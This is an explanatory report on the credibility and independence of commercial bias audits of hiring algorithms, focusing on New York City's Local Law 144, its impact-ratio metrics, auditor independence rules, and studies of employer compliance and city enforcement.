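# The credibility and independence of commercial bias audits of AI systems

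## What is a commercial bias audit, and what would make one credible?

In a commercial bias audit, a company pays an outside firm to test whether the outcomes of an automated system differ between demographic groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. These systems make or influence decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend money to, and whose benefit claim to investigate. The auditor usually delivers statistics, sometimes with a verdict. Much of the public evidence on these audits comes from hiring software, because New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools since July 2023.

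The company being audited, the auditee, normally chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement is awkward, but companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still rely on the results. Whether people should rely on a bias audit in the same way depends on who has which information, what the auditor measures, and what happens to an auditor who does the job badly.

### Money and information in one audit

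Suppose a retailer licenses a tool that reads résumés and decides which applicants a recruiter will see. The firm that supplies the tool is the vendor, and the retailer is the employer. Either may commission the audit. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find under the New York law and found that some vendors, as well as employers, had posted audits themselves.

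The retailer pays the vendor a licence fee, and whichever of the two wants the audit pays the auditor. The auditor's clients do not include the applicants or the regulator who might read the report.

Information is harder to trace because each party holds a different piece of it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes what each party controls. The vendor designs the algorithm but can see little of how it performs at a particular employer. The employer chooses the tool and its settings but cannot inspect the algorithm, and often receives only a high-level summary of how it works. Applicants can complain or opt out, but they don't know what they will lose by opting out and cannot see the scoring method or the filters. Regulators have enforcement power but struggle with the technology. Auditors can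 offer an outside assessment, but they have limited access to the software and its training data.

A single "tool" may also combine several firms' products. For example, one company's software parses the résumé, another's ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off score. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a parser that shows no bias on its own can contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. They base this on a literature review and a reading of three laws and did not attempt an audit, so their claim is better taken as a warning than as a proven limit.

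In the retailer's audit, the employer or the vendor gives the auditor a file listing who applied, each applicant's group where known, and whom the tool advanced. The auditor computes the rates and returns a report to the client. A summary may go on a website. Unless a law or a contract provides otherwise, the audited company decides what goes into the file and how much of the report to publish.

### Other people who could do the testing

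The retailer's own staff could calculate the same figures. Internal reviewers know the system and can get at its records, but they work for the company they are judging. In a discussion of audits at leading AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some companies still describe such teams as "independent" because the teams have some operational distance from the people who build the product. A third-party audit is more strictly defined as one carried out by an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. This definition doesn't cover financial ties, so a firm that earns half its income from one vendor is still a third party when it audits that vendor's software.

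Regulators can audit too. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a framework for auditing AI systems in public bodies and private firms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such an audit as covering an organisation's procedures, records and activities, which is much broader than comparing two rates. A regulator may also find in the company's favour. New York's review of the Apple Card, a case cited in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), cleared the bank Goldman Sachs of bias.

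Researchers and journalists sometimes investigate without the company's consent. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* also cites an exposé of hidden bias in mortgage-approval algorithms. Such investigators owe the company nothing and can publish what they like, but they must rely on public records, test applications or whatever the company chooses to disclose. In hiring, these sources can provide little evidence. Raghavan and colleagues, whose work *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) summarises, examined the fairness claims of firms that sell pre-employment assessments and found limited evidence, in forms that did not allow comparison between firms.

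A paid third-party audit falls between these. The auditor gets more data than a journalist would, because the client agrees to supply it, and is more independent of the client than an employee would be. Both advantages depend on the terms of the engagement.

### What the auditor calculates

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, so the rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

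impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, for women. Some tools score applicants and leave the decision to the employer. For these tools, New York's auditors use a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divide in the same way.

Readers of audits tend to judge an impact ratio against 0.8. The number comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal bodies. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The women in the example have an impact ratio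 of exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them instead of 40, their ratio would have been 0.78.

### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

Sharma and Molamohammadi overstate the four-fifths rule's status when they call it a legally established standard, because the regulation allows exceptions in both directions. Gaps smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. Larger gaps may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

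These exceptions matter because the impact ratio ignores sample size. If the retailer's tool were equally likely to advance a man or a woman, a gap as wide as 50 against 40 would still occur about one time in six, by a standard significance test, so the gap is weak evidence that the tool favors men. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, and 5,000 men and 4,500 women advanced, the women's impact ratio would rise to a comfortable 0.9, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. With ten applicants in each group, five men and three women advancing gives a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be due to chance.

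The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, *Select Issues*, called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and noted that courts often use statistical significance instead. It suggested that employers ask vendors which of the two they had relied on. The agency has since removed the guidance from its website, as the National Law Review reported in April 2026, but the removal did not change the underlying statute.

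A court must also decide more than whether two rates differ. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps of such a claim. First the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Then the employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

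An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, phrases the second step as a question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A tool that picked applicants by coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would measure nothing. A strength test might have a ratio well below 0.8 for women and still be lawful for a job that requires that strength.

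Computer scientists helped to blur the distinction between the 80 percent (or four-fifths) rule and disparate impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) used a version of the rule as its mathematical definition of disparate impact, while acknowledging that the Supreme Court had resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse an unequal effect. The formula spread more widely than these caveats, and the confusion became common enough to be the subject of a paper, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022).

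The rule's place in federal policy is now also in doubt. In the June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. It read disparate-impact liability as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, though statistics may still be one piece of evidence of intent. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

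None of this repeals the statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an article republished by the employment law firm Constangy, points out that Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991 and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. New York's rules have their own definition of the impact ratio, so auditors there would still calculate it.

### Who sells these audits, and who wants them

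The sellers are mostly specialists. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in their collection, with Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI appearing most often.

The most obvious reason to buy a commercial bias audit is that the law requires one, and New York's law is the clearest example. The *Daily Report* article adds that several other states, including California and New Jersey, have enacted or proposed requirements on bias testing, documentation or notice. Another reason is fear of lawsuits. An employer can be liable for a tool that someone else built, and the article warns that plaintiffs will generally sue the employer rather than the vendor. It advises employers to check whether anyone has independently validated a tool and to require cooperation with audits in the vendor's contract. The federal retreat on disparate impact has not obviously weakened these motives.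 *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts told employers not to treat it as permission to stop analysing adverse impact.

Vendors have their own commercial motive for commissioning audits. A customer worried about liability will ask whether the tool is biased, and an auditor's report is a convenient answer. Boards and shareholders may want reassurance too.

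These buyers want different things. A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to want accurate findings, preferably in private, while it can still change the tool. One that has to satisfy a statute may want the cheapest report that complies. A vendor wants a favourable report that will help sell its product. Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look sound without seriously testing it, and the risk is highest where the buyer has little use for unfavourable findings.

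### Four conditions of credibility

For outsiders to believe a bias audit, the auditor must first be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing. The definition was written for AI testing in general, but it also applies to bias audits. Undue influence usually comes through money. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they audit, and calls revenue from a client "material" once it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence.

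A credible auditor must also be competent. The divisions above are simple arithmetic, but the auditor has to know when they mislead, which groups to compare and what the tool does in practice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors carry out New York bias audits themselves, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to capture its effects or prevent discrimination, and proposes judging systems against explicit criteria. Even a competent auditor needs a clearly defined assignment. New York's law requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes, does not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Two competent auditors could read the law differently and report different results for the same employer.

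The auditor also needs access to real outcomes and applicants' demographic data, and enough knowledge of the system to interpret both. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists obstacles that auditors often face, including restricted data, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness fits the case.

Finally, auditors must face consequences for bad audits, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence to practise. Penalising an employer whose tool shows a wide gap between groups does not hold the auditor accountable, and may make audits less candid if the employer can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

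An auditor can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about independence, technical capability and the means to continue over time, which they call "not interchangeable". A journalist may be wholly independent but never see the data, while an in-house statistician may see all of it but report to a manager who needs the product to ship. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that took applicants' scores from a random-number generator. Even an honest, skilled auditor could learn nothing from such scores about how the tool treats real people. Consequences for the auditor are the easiest condition to overlook, because the report doesn't show when they are missing. A careful auditor and a careless one can produce similar tables, and readers have little basis for telling them apart unless someone can check the work and the careless auditor has something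 to lose.

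## What does New York City's hiring law require of an audit and its auditor?

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) in November of that year. The statute is about four pages long and leaves much of the detail to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it. DCWP took public comments on two drafts of its rules, issued in September and December 2022. The final version is in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and the agency began enforcing it in July 2023.

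Under the law, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool in advance. Employment agencies have the same duties. The law places no duties on vendors, although they built the software and often hold the data.

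### Which tools the law covers

The statute defines an AEDT as a computational process that draws on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. A tool qualifies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Most résumé-scoring products seem to fit this definition, but DCWP's rules limit the quoted phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

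Whether the retailer's résumé-scoring software is an AEDT depends on how the retailer uses the score. It is an AEDT if the retailer interviews the 20 highest scorers based on the score alone. It is also an AEDT if the score counts for 40 percent of the decision, and experience and a written test count for 30 percent each. If all three count equally, the law no longer covers the tool, because the score doesn't count for more than either of the other criteria. If a recruiter glances at the score, reads the résumé and makes up her own mind, the answer depends on how much the score swayed her, which she may not know herself.

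The employer makes this judgement and does not have to file it with anyone or explain it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studies the law using public comments and interviews with auditors. It points out that two employers could license the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether the law applies. Applicants have no formal way to challenge either decision. Early on, the lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) told employers in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition appears to let them use a tool without an audit if the use is not one of the three listed.

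The rules also cover a tool only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. Groves and colleagues observe that a formula with weights that a manager set by hand therefore falls outside the law, even if the manager chose the weights to discriminate. They go too far when they describe the definition as limited to deep learning, since an ordinary regression, in which the computer estimates the weights, appears to meet it.

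DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, adds that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. An employer needs no audit to use software for searching a résumé bank or deciding whom to invite to apply. The job must also be linked to the city, for example because the employee works at least part of the time at an office there.

### Who narrowed the definition

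In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society argued that the department's draft rules covered only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly, while the Council had meant to cover tools that "substantially assist" it. It pointed out that in most commercial systems, the software sorts and scores applicants and people make the final choice.

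This objection is only partly right, because the law counts early screening as an employment decision. The first worked example in DCWP's rules involves a tool that only screens résumés and schedules interviews. The real gap is for scores that a recruiter reads alongside other material, because the employer can plausibly argue that no single factor dominated the decision.

Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the December draft. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers of hiring systems, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Labour unions and other workers' groups hardly took part, and few comments discussed in detail what the law would mean for job applicants. Vendors and platforms called the law too broad and too onerous, and pressed for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audit.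 One platform wanted to let an internal team do the audit instead of an independent auditor. The audit firms favoured independent audits, which they hoped to sell. Civil society groups asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the criterion, as industry commenters had asked.

Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also told them that vendors and large employers had worked to weaken it. The successive drafts support a more limited claim. A comparison by Ogletree Deakins shows that the September 2022 draft already contained the three-part test. In December DCWP changed only the last part, from "overrule or modify" to "overrule". That change mattered, because a score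 that moved an applicant from a recruiter's "yes" pile to the "maybe" pile would have counted under the earlier wording. But the comments on the December draft cannot have produced a test that already existed, so industry's success in that round was in keeping it. Any lobbying that shaped the original test came earlier, and the 46 comments are not evidence of it. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers.

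### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor must report the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. These categories come from a federal reporting form. The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

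The law probably uses the impact ratio because it is easy to obtain. An auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains. The same paper calls the ratio limited and misleading when used as the only test of fairness.

DCWP's first worked example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The tool advanced 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving them the lowest ratio in the example, 0.789. If it had advanced one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

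The example also contains an arithmetic mistake. In the table by race, the tool advances 204 of 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, or 50 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table that combines race and sex, it advances 44 percent of the Hispanic men and 43 percent of the Hispanic women, so the rate for the whole group must be between 43 and 44 percent. Using the second table's figures, the ratio would be 0.84. A reader can find the mistake from the rates alone, but recalculating the ratio exactly also requires the number of people in each group, which the final rules require employers to publish.

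One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the method has a deeper statistical flaw. Analysts of disparate impact traditionally choose which groups to compare before they look at the data. New York's ratio instead compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, and a small group can have the highest rate by chance. In DCWP's second example, which has 168 applicants, two of the combined groups share the highest rate, 75 percent, and one of them consists of four men.

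### Why the scoring rate can miss bias

For tools that only score applicants, DCWP's first draft would have required auditors to compare the groups' average scores. The second draft replaced the average with the scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the sample median.

The median divides the applicants in half, so the scoring rate shows roughly what would happen if the employer advanced the top 50 percent. Employers often select a much smaller share. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, wrote in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 per position.

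Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92, which is close to parity. But the retailer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43. The auditor can calculate the 0.92 correctly, and the employer can publish it, without revealing the larger gap in interviews.

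Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, made this criticism before DCWP adopted the final rules. All four authors worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits. They treat the impact ratio as a curve, with a different value for every possible cut-off:

impact ratio at a cut-off = share of the group that scores at or above it ÷ the highest such share in any group

New York's measure is a single point on that curve, at the median. In one of the paper's theoretical cases, two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same average and median, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The impact ratio is then exactly 1 whether it is based on the average or the median, however much the spreads differ. If the standard deviations are 15 and 5 points, about 16 percent of the more spread-out group score above 65, against about 0.1 percent of the other group. An employer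 with a cut-off of 65 would interview almost nobody from the less spread-out group.

The paper also uses real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. The paper compares each model's ratio at the median with its ratio at 50, once for gender and once for ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In four of them, only one of the two measures put a group below 0.8, and in three of those four, the median measure missed the gap. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

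These results show that the problem occurs in practice, but not that it is common. One of the three missed gaps was trivial, a fall from 0.80 to 0.79, and in the fourth case the median measure showed a gap that the real cut-off did not. The company's cut-off was also in the middle of the scale, so the data do not show how the median measure performs for an employer that interviews one applicant in ten, where the two measures can differ most.

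Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over all cut-offs, and the other reports the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They concede that an auditor who knows the employer's actual cut-off should test the tool there instead. The rules allow this, because the required calculations are a minimum, but a client has no obligation to pay for it. Holistic AI warned DCWP in January 2023 that scores clustered at two extremes could make the metric misleading, but DCWP kept it.

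### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this online for six months after it last uses the tool.

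Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must mention the tool and the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. According to DCWP, a general notice on the employer's website is enough, and ten business days after posting it the employer can use the tool for any vacancy, including one it advertises later. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the rules the employer does not have to provide one. Two auditors told Groves and colleagues that such notices do not give applicants enough information to decide whether to accept the tool or even whether to apply.

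The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for each further violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Every day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000 for the missing audit. Each failure to give notice is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could owe far more, although one auditor in the Groves study thought it unclear whether fines apply per applicant. WilmerHale expects DCWP to enforce its laws more aggressively, so its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to inventory their AEDTs.

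These penalties apply only to those who use the tool. The law gives auditors no duties of their own, so an auditor who does the work badly faces no fine under it.

### What the law does not require

Several things that a reader might expect of a mandatory audit are missing from the law and the rules:

- There is no passing score. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool.
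- The employer does not have to repair the tool or take any other specific action in response to the results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.
- The auditor needs no qualification. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.
- Nobody has to file the audit with the city. The summary goes on the employer's website, and the full report can stay private.
- The summary does not have to name the auditor or disclose who paid for the work.
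- The auditor does not have to test whether the tool predicts performance in the job, or whether it disadvantages older or disabled applicants.
- The results do not have to meet any particular standard of statistical significance.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

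The law sets no passing score, but the four-fifths rule still comes up in these audits. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up the rule's 0.8 threshold as a flawed target that they still had to address because it mattered to their clients.

Introduction 2602, a bill before the City Council, would go much further by requiring third-party validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026) opposed the bill on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, arguing that it could work as an approval system even for low-risk software.

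### Who counts as independent

The statute requires an independent auditor but does not define independence. DCWP's first draft excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. After the first round of comments, the agency wrote a stricter definition, although the test for an AEDT became slightly looser. An independent auditor must now be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues within the scope" of the audit. The definition excludes anyone who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing the AEDT". It also excludes anyone who, "at any point during the bias audit", has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool, or holds "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either.

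An auditor paid by the vendor can meet this definition. DCWP confirms that a vendor may have an independent auditor test its own tool, and in the rules' first example, the employer asks the vendor for the audit and the vendor supplies the data. The fee alone cannot count as a forbidden financial interest, because if it did, no paid auditor could qualify.

The rules are less clear about an auditor that also sells the vendor other services, such as staff training or an audit of a different product. A consultancy contract is not ordinarily an employment relationship. Whether the income from it amounts to a "material indirect financial interest" is uncertain, because the rules do not define the phrase or limit how much of its revenue an auditor may earn from one client. Nor do they list any services that an auditor may not sell. A regulator could argue that a firm that depends on one vendor for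 most of its income cannot judge impartially, but the firm could reply that such dependence is not among the specific exclusions. The exclusion for employment applies only "during the bias audit", so an auditor could leave a job with the vendor the day before the audit starts, or take one the day after it ends.

The rules are strictest about auditors who helped to build the tool. They exclude these auditors with no time limit, and DCWP's guidance applies the exclusion wherever the person works now. But it isn't always clear what counts as helping to build a tool. A consultant who finds that a résumé scorer penalises gaps in employment, recommends that the vendor remove that factor, and then audits the revised tool seems to have been involved in developing it. It is less clear whether the rules exclude a consultant who only organised the vendor's records so that an audit was possible, and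 DCWP has not answered that question.

### How auditors read the independence rule

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most worked at data science firms, consultancies, law firms or companies that sell compliance software. Some auditors who had published audits declined, and the study covers only the law's first months. It is therefore better evidence of what disagreements existed than of how common each view was.

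The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit by helping them collect and organise data. Others carried out the audit and wrote the report, and some of those also advised the client on how to reduce any disparities. A few certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Several firms offered more than one of these services, and many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with.

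One interviewee at a law firm saw no conflict between giving advice and being independent under the law. Two at compliance software firms thought that an auditor must not advise at all, so they refused to call themselves auditors and sold preparation services, which they said paid better than audits. Another auditor wanted the independence rule to be more flexible, saying that working closely with clients to improve their record-keeping had made a better audit possible. This is a reasonable point about competence and access, but it means the auditor assesses data they helped to organise.

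Interviewees reported that a few employers did some early audits in-house, reasoning that another department of the same company was independent. The law's ban on employment relationships clearly rules this out.

Independence also did little to help auditors obtain data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often controls the records. Interviewees described vendors who resisted sharing them and confidentiality agreements that got in the way. One said some clients were "frugal" with data and gave full access only after the first results pointed to a problem. Another warned that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". DCWP asks only that the published summary explain any limits on the data.

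Groves and colleagues regard the preparatory and advisory work as essential but want future laws to define it and distinguish it from auditing. They recommend professional standards for auditors, possibly with an oversight body like the one that supervises the accountants who audit US public companies. Their other proposals include duties for vendors as well as employers, a regulator-run public repository of audits, clearer definitions of which tools the law covers, and legal protection for auditors who need access to data.

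## Do employers comply, and can anyone tell?

New York City keeps no register of bias audits, so anyone who wants to know which employers have published one has to search their websites. Wright and colleagues (2024) ran such a search for *Null Compliance* in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to act like determined job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

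Only 267 of these employers were hiring in the city at the time. Of those, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit and 12 (4 percent) had posted a notice.

The figure for audits may be too high because the researchers added employers from a pilot search, which had already found audits at 14 employers, to a sample made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They then drew the 391 at random from the combined list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, the draw would have picked about 11 of them, which is more than half of the 18. Other errors led to undercounting. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also missed at least two reports, which came to light when Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check.

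The documents were hard to find even for people trained to look for them. Employers put them in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were in fact audits. In some apparent notices, companies said they did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT.

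### What a missing report means

It is tempting to conclude that 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law, but the study does not support this. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no report or notice and cannot tell whether the law required one. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, and the employer itself may be complying or not. They list seven situations that could produce this result. Under DCWP's rules, some are breaches and others are lawful:

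| What may lie behind the missing document | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses an AEDT but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its software is out of scope | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
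| It sends its notice by email or post | No, though the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the document somewhere obscure | Depends on where |

To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would need to know how many employers the law covers. The 14 employers that posted audits would represent 70 percent compliance if 20 of the 267 employers hiring in the city used covered tools, but 7 percent if 200 did. The 14 may also include employers that had no duty to post, such as the one with the disclaimer.

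Emailing the employers did not help much. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which could mean either that they had no screening software or that they had judged their software exempt. Companies confident of their position may also have been more willing to reply. Of the other three, two supplied audits and one said it used AEDTs elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs.

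### The state's audit of the enforcer

A regulator can learn more than a researcher because it can demand an employer's records. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local agencies, published findings on how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

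The state auditors interviewed city officials, read DCWP's procedures and phoned 311, the city's general hotline, with test complaints. They also rechecked DCWP's review of published audits, and searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers or vendors that the law might cover.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints, but the complaint system worked badly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, and that DCWP had not looked into why it received so few complaints. A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that 3 of 12 test calls were routed correctly and that there were two real complaints in two years.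 Twelve calls are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that the system was unreliable.

Better phone routing would solve only part of the problem. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used an AEDT without the required audit, but an applicant who received no notice would rarely know that the employer had used one. Employers that neither audit their tools nor disclose them are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

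DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" for these decisions or consulted the city's technology office. One company could account for several potential violations, and some might turn out not to be violations, so the count does not show how many companies broke the law. Still, the gap suggests that a clean result from DCWP was weak evidence that a company had complied.

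The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with posted audits. DCWP was therefore checking the employers that had most visibly tried to comply, and even a perfect review of them would have revealed nothing about companies without posted audits.

### What DCWP agreed to change

The Comptroller's office made 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints, central tracking, more help from the technology office, and closer investigation through interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It also wanted DCWP to look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

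DCWP agreed to adopt ten recommendations fully and one partly. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency promised to train staff, track complaints, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renewed them each year. It would not research the low number of complaints or create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified, though it might look at some of them.

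The agency's statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is a weak defence, because it would have had little such evidence even if most covered employers were breaking the law. Most test complaints were misrouted, and the agency had checked only companies that posted audits. The Comptroller's findings don't show that most employers were breaking the law either, since nobody inspected a representative group of those that had posted nothing.

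Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have carried out such inspections. Wright and colleagues state that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. The second account is more convincing because DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, and WilmerHale notes that the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

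### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also given the agency more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division could help it with complex, data-driven investigations. WilmerHale bases its forecast of tougher enforcement partly on Levine's first ten months as commissioner, and counts algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities.

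The early results were mostly in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. It also describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency for charging job seekers prohibited fees. Local Law 144 covers employment agencies, but this case was not about AI. In August, when the Comptroller's audit was eight months old, a legal briefing by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented it as the development under Local Law 144 that employers should know about.

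In October Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI. In a speech a week earlier, he had emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. That emphasis could lead to more cases under Local Law 144, although the same investigators also have to cover pricing and subscriptions.

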